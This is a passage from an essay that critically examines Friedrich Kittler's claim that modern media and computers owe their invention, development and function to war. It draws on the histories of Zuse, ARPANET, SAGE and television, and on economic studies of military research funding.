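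This shows that Turing took codebreaking seriously as a task for intelligent machines, and his war work is the obvious reason. But it isn't evidence that his idea of a computer came from that work, because he had published the idea twelve years earlier and was discussing here what machines might do next. In the same report he also suggests chess, bridge, translation and mathematics. He liked games and cryptography partly because they require little contact with the outside world, which suited a machine without eyes or hands. His comparison also works against Kittler, who cites him to support a contrast between finding a key and finding a law of nature, when Turing thought the two problems were very similar.

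The other two people Kittler names, Claude Shannon and von Neumann, also did related work in peacetime. Shannon wrote about secrecy systems during the war, but he had already shown in his 1937 master's thesis how circuits of electrical switches can carry out logical operations. Kittler says von Neumann replaced the sand table of the Prussian war game with the mathematics of game theory. Von Neumann proved the central theorem of that theory in a 1928 paper on parlour games.

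### Zuse's living room

Goldstrasz and Pantle's main objection to Kittler is the case of Konrad Zuse, who built computers in Germany, as they put it, "in spite of the war". Zuse, a structural engineer, joined the Henschel aircraft company in 1935 but soon left to build a calculating machine in his parents' living room with money from friends and relatives. The first machine, finished in 1938, was entirely mechanical and never worked reliably, but the third, the Z3, did. History of Information's *Key Contributions of Konrad Zuse to the History of Computer Design* dates the Z3's completion to 12 May 1941 and describes a machine with 2,400 relays (electromagnetic switches) that read its program from holes punched in discarded cinema film.

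During the war, Zuse's small firm had such a low priority that it had to get materials illegally or from waste bins. Goldstrasz and Pantle allow one exception to this civilian story. Between 1942 and 1944, Henschel used Zuse's S1, a special machine, to calculate wing measurements for remote-controlled flying bombs. Since Zuse had acquired his knowledge privately, they reverse Kittler's phrase and call the S1 a military misuse of civilian equipment.

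Zuse was less independent of the war than this suggests. The army called him up in 1939 and released him the next year to work on those bombs at Henschel. The German aviation research establishment, where Plendl had worked on the bombers' beams, paid for part of the Z3 because it wanted to automate its own calculations. Goldstrasz and Pantle mention the money but not where it came from. Still, IEEE Computer Society's *Konrad Zuse* is right that Zuse could not persuade the Nazi government to back his work properly. His friend Helmut Schreyer proposed an electronic version with about 2,000 tubes, but officials did not see it as a strategic weapon and turned it down as unimportant for the war.

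Zuse's work therefore refutes the strongest form of the invention claim, that it took a war to produce a computer. He had the idea in peacetime and built his first machine before 1939. His work is much weaker evidence against the development claim, because bombing destroyed the Z3, almost nobody outside Germany had heard of it, and later designers learned nothing from it. It was also far slower than the electronic machines that the British and American governments paid for. Goldstrasz and Pantle concede that war is "a particularly fertile substrate" for new media, because each side keeps breaking the other's secret systems and has to replace its own.

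### Telephones, punched cards and telegraphs

Before Zuse, Charles Babbage had designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1830s, to be controlled by punched cards like those of a silk loom, but he never managed to build it. Herman Hollerith's card machines counted the American census of 1890, and his business later became part of IBM. Bletchley Park's codebreakers turned to this existing industry for their Bombes, ordering them from the British Tabulating Machine Company, which had been selling Hollerith's machines to offices.

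In 1939, the physicist John Atanasoff and his student Clifford Berry began building an electronic machine in Iowa to solve systems of equations, with a few thousand dollars from their college and a research foundation. It could not run other programs, and its card equipment never worked well enough. The war ended the project, because Atanasoff left for a navy laboratory in 1942. But Mauchly had visited him in 1941, and in 1973 an American court invalidated the ENIAC patent, partly because it found that the inventors had taken ideas from Atanasoff.

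Bell Labs wanted a calculator because designing telephone filters involved a lot of tedious arithmetic. George Stibitz built one from telephone relays, and it went into use in January 1940. That September, mathematicians at a meeting in New Hampshire typed problems into a teleprinter and received the answers by wire from the machine in New York.

Stibitz's demonstration fits the theory of another German media scholar, Hartmut Winkler, better than Kittler's. Winkler (2023), in *The Computer*, argues that the computer descends from telegraphy, whereas historians usually say that computers stood alone for decades until someone connected them. Telegraph wires were fast, but people at each end had to read the message, choose a free line, encode the text and often write it down again for the next stretch. Machines gradually took over these jobs. Morse's apparatus recorded incoming signals on paper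 tape, punched tape automated sending from 1858, teleprinters removed the need to know Morse code, and dialling replaced the clerk who chose the line. For Winkler, the computer completes this process because it can handle both the message and its address. Inside the computer, too, data constantly travel from one address to another.

Most of this argument rests on resemblance. Two systems can work alike without one having come from the other, and Winkler does not show that any particular designer was thinking of a telegraph office. The wartime machines provide some of the missing evidence. A telephone engineer designed Colossus, which read teleprinter tape and attacked a cipher produced by a teleprinter attachment. Even the best military example thus depended on a communications industry that predated the war. Kittler could reply that the optical telegraph served armies first, which is largely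 true, but the electric telegraph developed mainly alongside railways, newspapers and trade.

### The Cold War as a customer

The claim about the computer's development is best supported for the period after 1945. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimates that in 1950 the US government was spending 15 to 20 million dollars a year on developing computers, while industry spent less than 5 million. Most of the government's money came from the military. Between 1949 and 1959, government contracts paid for 59 per cent of computer research at the big American firms, including IBM and General Electric. The physicist Jürgen Altmann also calls the military the main funder of computers, software and networks for decades. He quotes an American army history that traces all modern computers to ENIAC and three other army machines. The army is describing its own importance there, but the funding figures show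 that the military was a major customer.

The largest project was SAGE, an air-defence network that the US Air Force began in the 1950s after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Radar stations sent their data over telephone lines to computers in more than twenty centres, where operators picked out aircraft on a screen with a light gun. SAGE gave the industry reliable magnetic memory and long experience with machines that respond immediately. IBM, which built the computers, soon used that experience in an airline booking system. But Schröter writes that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed SAGE to be completely unfit for its purpose.

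Kittler traces both the computer monitor and the joystick to early-warning radar. He is roughly right about the monitor, but the joystick is older. A better military example, which he missed, is the joystick German airmen used in 1943 to steer Henschel's radio-controlled bombs, the same kind of weapon for which Zuse's S1 did its calculations. In his 1986 book, Kittler had used the joystick as an example of the persistence claim, writing that President Reagan welcomed Atari games as training for future bomber pilots.

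Schröter answers this well. If the military built its purposes into the joystick, then institutions can shape a technology. Companies and users can therefore shape it too, and their purposes may replace the military ones.

### ARPANET

ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, funded ARPANET, the computer network from which the Internet developed. Kittler's lecture gets the details of its history wrong. It says that the early plan was to connect military command posts with elite universities, and that the network spread across the world through fibre-optic cables that NATO laid in the Atlantic to carry intelligence data. The first four sites, in 1969, were in fact three universities and a research institute. The network reached Europe in 1973 by satellite, and telephone companies opened the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic in 1988. Kittler could have cited the satellite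 link in support of his thesis, though, since it ran to a Norwegian station used to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

A more common version of the military story, which Altmann also gives, is that ARPANET was meant to survive a nuclear war. Schröter, who relies partly on the historian Janet Abbate, traces this version to a network that Paul Baran designed for that purpose in the early 1960s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the air force had founded. The network, which nobody built, would have had no centre that an enemy could destroy. It would have cut each message into blocks of equal length, which could take different routes and come together again at the other end. Baran wanted encryption at every node and the nodes in guarded buildings, far enough apart that one weapon could not destroy two.

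Donald Davies worked out the same method independently at a British government laboratory in 1965. He wanted cheap, quick access to computers, and new products for the British computer industry. Lawrence Roberts, who was in charge of ARPANET, first heard of the method from one of Davies's colleagues at a conference in October 1967, and studied Baran's reports only afterwards. Roberts wanted to let researchers use each other's expensive computers, and he left out Baran's guarded buildings and encryption.

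Roberts told Schröter in 2000 that the official plan for ARPANET contained nothing about nuclear war. He and his colleagues had an interest in saying so, since it made the network their own idea. One of them, Leonard Kleinrock, had admitted ten years earlier that every proposal had to show some military relevance to get money. But later events support their account. Electronic mail, which nobody had planned as a main use, soon made up much of the traffic. A military communications agency took charge in 1975 and tried to restrict access. When that failed, the military moved its own traffic to a separate network in 1983, and gave its successor the kind of protection Baran had wanted. The armed forces would not have needed a second network if ARPANET had been a military command network from the start.

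Schröter also doubts that a military origin explains much about a network's design. SAGE depended on central computers, which people have seen as reflecting the military chain of command. ARPANET had no centre, and Abbate thinks such networks reflect the scattered operations of the American forces. If opposite designs are both typically military, calling a network military doesn't explain why it has one design rather than the other. Hellige (2006), another historian of technology, thinks it rather pointless to look for a father of the Internet, given how many separate inventions went into it.

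By 1998 Kittler had noticed that the relation between armies and the computer industry was changing. In the lecture he says that the US Army has given up its dream of having the best equipment made specially for it, and now buys on the open market like everyone else. This is a large concession, because an army that buys ordinary computers is using civilian equipment for military purposes, as Henschel did with the S1. Kittler still uses the language of war, but applies it to the companies, comparing Bill Gates to a *condottiere*, a mercenary captain of Renaissance Italy. Heilmann and Schröter, writing in 2023, give an example of escalation without war. They explain the boom in machine learning by the mass of data that computers had produced as they spread through society, which made the technique possible and necessary.

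## Whether war is needed to explain new media

Kittler's general argument could still be right if every faulty example were replaced by a better one that supported the same conclusion. It has three premises: every modern medium has passed through a military stage, it would not have become a medium without that stage, and it keeps its military function when civilians use it. The last premise is the persistence claim. The other two mix the invention and development claims, and they are ambiguous because a "military stage" can mean that an army invented something, paid for it or merely used it.

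### Finding the army in every story

Armies have used almost everything, including bicycles, tinned food and wristwatches, so the fact that soldiers once used a medium does little to show that war explains it. To show that war matters, Kittler would have to compare media that owed a lot to armies with media that did not, and look at military signalling devices that never became media. Instead he picks out the people and firms with links to the armed forces from the many behind each medium.

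Kittler's example for the typewriter is Remington, a gun maker that needed other products after the Civil War. Remington adapted the machine for factory production, starting in 1873, but the design came from Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee newspaper editor, and Remington was by then making sewing machines as well as guns. Kittler's example for film is Étienne-Jules Marey, a French physiologist who in 1882 built a rifle-shaped camera that took twelve pictures a second. Marey took the mechanism from firearms, but he used the camera to study how birds flew and had no military purpose.

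Kittler also chooses where each story begins. In the 1998 lecture on information warfare, he calls the first postal service "naturally military". Yet Assyrian merchants were sending clay letters by donkey caravan in the nineteenth century BC, more than a thousand years before the Persian kings had relays of riders. Whether the merchants' system counts as a postal service depends on whether one needs fixed relays, a question Kittler passes over when he writes "naturally".

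Kittler treats the German motorways similarly. His essay on them in the collection *Operation Valhalla* (2021) concludes, as quoted in Anders Engberg-Pedersen's review of the book, that "Peace is the continuation of war with the same means of transportation". But a private association was planning a motorway from Hamburg to Basel in the 1920s, and historians have mostly found that the army, which moved by rail, took little interest in the network.

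Kittler could reasonably reply that every history has to start somewhere. Popular histories of entertainment usually start with a lone inventor and leave out the state, so he is correcting a real bias. He could add that a medium begins when large numbers of people can use it, not when someone builds a prototype. By that definition, the history of radio can reasonably start in 1914. But he would then be giving up the claim that media were invented as military equipment, and the rest of his thesis would depend on what would have happened without the war.

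### What would have happened otherwise

Historians cannot observe a twentieth century without wars, so to judge whether new media needed war they rely on indirect evidence from independent inventors, countries at peace and projects that a war interrupted. Emil Post's paper machine and the American radio amateurs are evidence of this kind, and both count against Kittler.

Television, which Kittler assigns to the phase that began with the First World War, is harder to judge. The BBC opened a regular service in November 1936, and its audience had some 20,000 sets by 1 September 1939, when it closed the service because of the war. The service did not reopen for almost seven years, until June 1946. Meanwhile, British radar engineers were using tubes and receivers that manufacturers had developed for television. But the American government also paid the electronics company RCA to develop a much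 more sensitive camera tube, the image orthicon, for guided bombs, and American broadcasters used it for the next twenty years. I doubt anyone can say with confidence whether the war brought popular television forward or held it back.

If the war brought popular television forward by five years, that would explain when it arrived but not why it exists. Most of the evidence for the development claim likewise concerns timing, so it does not establish Kittler's premise that the medium would not have existed without the military stage.

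His best answer is that timing can decide which technology wins, because once buyers and manufacturers have settled on one, a rival that arrives later may never catch up. Perhaps people came to hear concerts by radio, and not over telephone wires as subscribers to the Paris *Théâtrophone* had done, because tubes were cheap in 1918. This is plausible, but it turns a claim about whether a medium exists into one about which form it takes, and Kittler would have to show case by case that the war decided the form.

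Packer and Reeves (2025), in *Pulp to Plutonium*, describe a case where war may have driven media innovation. They share Kittler's belief that war drives such innovation, though they note that critics have attacked his version extensively, and they focus on raw materials rather than machines. In 1860 the United States made more paper than any other country, nearly all of it from cotton rags. The Union's blockade of the South then cut off the Union's own mills from cotton, and by the end of 1862 the price of paper had doubled. Northern mills experimented with other plants and settled on wood pulp, which transformed the paper industry worldwide.

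Packer and Reeves credit the war with too much here, since a Saxon weaver, Friedrich Keller, had made paper from ground wood in the 1840s. Still, the wartime shortage of rags gave mills a strong reason to turn to it. The example supports the view that war changes media, but it doesn't fit Kittler's phrase about army equipment, because no army had asked for wood pulp.

### What researchers on innovation have found

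The economist Vernon Ruttan reluctantly came to a conclusion close to Kittler's from quite different material. He had shared the doubts of the historian John Nef, who argued in 1950 that industrial progress owed little to war. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan (2006) studied the history of technologies that many industries can use and build on, known as general-purpose technologies, including aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the Internet and satellites. He concludes that each industry would have been "substantially delayed" without military research money and military orders.

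Military orders matter as much as military research, because an army will pay a high price for early versions of a product while the manufacturer learns to make it cheaply. In 1962 the American government bought nearly all the integrated circuits made in the country, at an average of about 50 dollars each. By 1968 the average price was a little over 2 dollars, and the military share had fallen to about 37 per cent. But the transistor, on which these circuits depend, was developed at Bell Labs, part of the telephone industry.

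Ruttan's conclusion supports only the development claim, since a delayed industry still arrives eventually. His method has the same weakness as Kittler's, because he chose technologies that had succeeded with military support. The *Review article* on his book in *The Economics of Peace and Security Journal* criticizes him for covering only the post-war United States and for doing research too casual to support his conclusions.

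Another question is whether new media needed war itself or only the funding that militaries provided. According to Ruttan (2008), economic theory implies that general-purpose technologies need public investment, which in practice came largely from the military. On this account, a new technology needs a rich and patient customer, such as an army. A telephone monopoly can also fill this role, as Bell Labs showed with the vocoder and stereo. Ruttan, however, thought defence orders were unlikely to produce revolutionary technologies again without a major war.

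The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat have better evidence because they can compare places that received more wartime money with places that received less. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent over 500 million dollars on more than 2,000 research contracts with firms and universities, much of it for radar and other electronics. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat grouped American patents by county and field of technology, measured how much of the wartime invention in each group the office had funded, and tracked the groups over the following decades.

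Patenting grew faster after the war in places where the office had paid for more research, and so did the number of high-tech firms and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, long after the contracts had ended, apparently because researchers and firms attract others to the same place. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the fields that the office had supported.

This strongly supports the development claim and goes slightly beyond it, since wartime money influenced what people invented later as well as how fast they improved what they had. But a comparison between counties can't establish how much the whole country would have invented in peacetime, or separate the effect of war from the effect of spending half a billion dollars on research, which a government could in principle do without a war.

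The historian David Edgerton questions claims that technologies and wars have large effects. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that historians exaggerate a technology's importance when they compare it with nothing instead of the best available alternative. One of his examples is the V-2, the German rocket that fascinated Kittler. It used resources that could have built thousands of aircraft, and more people died making it than were killed by its attacks.

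The same reasoning applies to media. Crediting the war with the image orthicon requires subtracting what the engineers would otherwise have done, including whatever Alan Blumlein might have achieved in stereo had he not left it for radar. Edgerton's *Warfare State*, also from 2006, adds that the British armed forces were major funders of research between the world wars. Much of Ruttan's evidence likewise comes from Cold War procurement, so it supports a claim about armed forces, which also buy equipment in peacetime, better than a claim about war. Edgerton's argument allows for the development claim in particular cases but undermines the idea that media in general depend on war.

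### Whether the military function survives

None of these researchers set out to test the persistence claim. The main objection to it is logical, since an object's origin does not determine how people later use it. A tape recorder from a propaganda ministry's broadcaster can record Bing Crosby, and the typewriter Sholes designed for civilians can type military orders. Kittler needs a mechanism that carries the original purpose into the new use.

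In "Playback", a 1999 lecture on radio drama, Kittler argues that early radio plays won an audience by replaying the sounds of a war that had changed how people perceived the world, with a mine explosion taking the place of the enemy. Fabian Lorenz Winter finds this argument apt in his review of *Operation Valhalla*. Kittler is probably thinking of Richard Hughes's *Danger*, which the BBC broadcast in 1924 and which takes place in a Welsh coal mine after the lights fail. A simpler explanation for that setting is that the characters can see no more than the listeners can. Some listeners must still have thought of the trenches, but reminding people of a war does not prepare them for another one.

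A stronger reply would be that users have less freedom than they imagine. Winthrop-Young takes "Media determine our situation" to mean that media do so especially when people believe they are in control. GPS is a good example, though not one of Kittler's, because a military function survived in its civilian use. The US military built it, still runs it, and until May 2000 deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate.

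It survived because the military kept the satellites, not because the military had invented them. In 1914 the German navy took over the stations at Norddeich and Nauen, which had been carrying civilian traffic. Military control at the time explains both cases, while military origin would explain only the first.

### Why Kittler puts war first

The evidence for the general argument is mixed, and Winthrop-Young has returned several times to the question of why Kittler held to it. His 2011 book has a section called "Why War? From Peenemünde to Pynchon". The title refers to the Baltic base where German engineers developed the V-2 rocket and to Thomas Pynchon, the American novelist who wrote about the rocket. The remains of the rocket programme impressed Kittler as a child in East Germany, where people could not discuss it openly.

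Kittler also had a theoretical reason to turn to war. In Winthrop-Young and van den Oever's dialogue *Rethinking the Materiality of Technical Media*, Winthrop-Young explains how much Kittler took from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described history as a series of breaks between systems of knowledge, with no central subject developing through them. This description leaves open what causes the breaks. Kittler largely dismissed explanations that appeal to society or human intentions, and war seems to be a cause that requires neither.

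Kittler's language made the answer more attractive. In the same dialogue, Winthrop-Young calls his media theory a theory of "fighting terms", in which every important concept is also a weapon against other scholars. Winthrop-Young's 2002 article "Drill and Distraction in the Yellow Submarine" describes a wider fashion for such language. In a passage that the blog post *Data of the World, Unite!* reproduces, he observes that words like "guerrilla" and "revolution" moved from street politics to information technology as large-scale activism declined. In this language, information became a new proletariat for hackers to free. So when Kittler writes about war, it is sensible to ask whether he means it literally or figuratively.

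Kittler's main sources for this idea are the French theorist Paul Virilio and the novelist Thomas Pynchon. Virilio's *War and Cinema* describes how film and modern warfare developed together, for instance through aerial reconnaissance, and historians can check its examples. In Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow* (1973), a character suspects that the politics of the Second World War was theatre and that the war was really driven by the needs of technology. Pynchon knew about missiles from working as a technical writer at Boeing, but he gives this suspicion to a character in a book full of paranoia. Kittler, who has three essays on Pynchon in *Operation Valhalla*, comes close to treating it as a historical finding.

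The idea that technologies start wars to serve their own development also conflicts with the maxim that war is the father of all things, which requires war to be an independent cause of media. Engberg-Pedersen describes both views in Kittler's work, that war produces media and that media may have war as their inherent goal, with human beings as mere appendages. Packer and Reeves accept that war and media shape each other, which is reasonable but gives no reason to treat war as the primary cause.

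In his introduction to *Operation Valhalla*, Winthrop-Young criticizes Kittler's project on moral grounds. He calls it a "polemodicy", by analogy with theodicy, the attempt to justify God's goodness despite the evil in the world. A polemodicy justifies wars by "showing the benefits, or at least the evolutionary necessity, of conflicts". Winter quotes the passage and considers it particularly relevant to German media theory. Kittler could answer that he explains wars without approving of them. But claiming that wars were necessary for modern media helps to justify them, and the counterfactual evidence gives that claim little support.

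Winthrop-Young also finds it disturbing that Kittler hardly dealt in these writings with the technology of the Holocaust or with the part played in it by Mittelbau-Dora, a concentration camp where prisoners built V-2 rockets. In 1986 Kittler wrote, wrongly, that Konrad Zuse's Z4 computer had helped to design the V-2s at the camp, and he did not correct the error. Thorsten Ries, in his review of *Operation Valhalla*, thinks Winthrop-Young is too hard on the mistake about Zuse, whose team included forced labourers, but he agrees about the larger omission.

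Engberg-Pedersen makes the related criticism that Kittler reduces war to communications media and hardware, and that his fascination with weapons at times seems detached from their purpose. He sees a partial exception in "Manners of Death in War", a 1999 lecture in which Kittler defines war by the different kinds of death that weapons and technologies produce. This definition includes the victims but still leaves out the people who order the killing.
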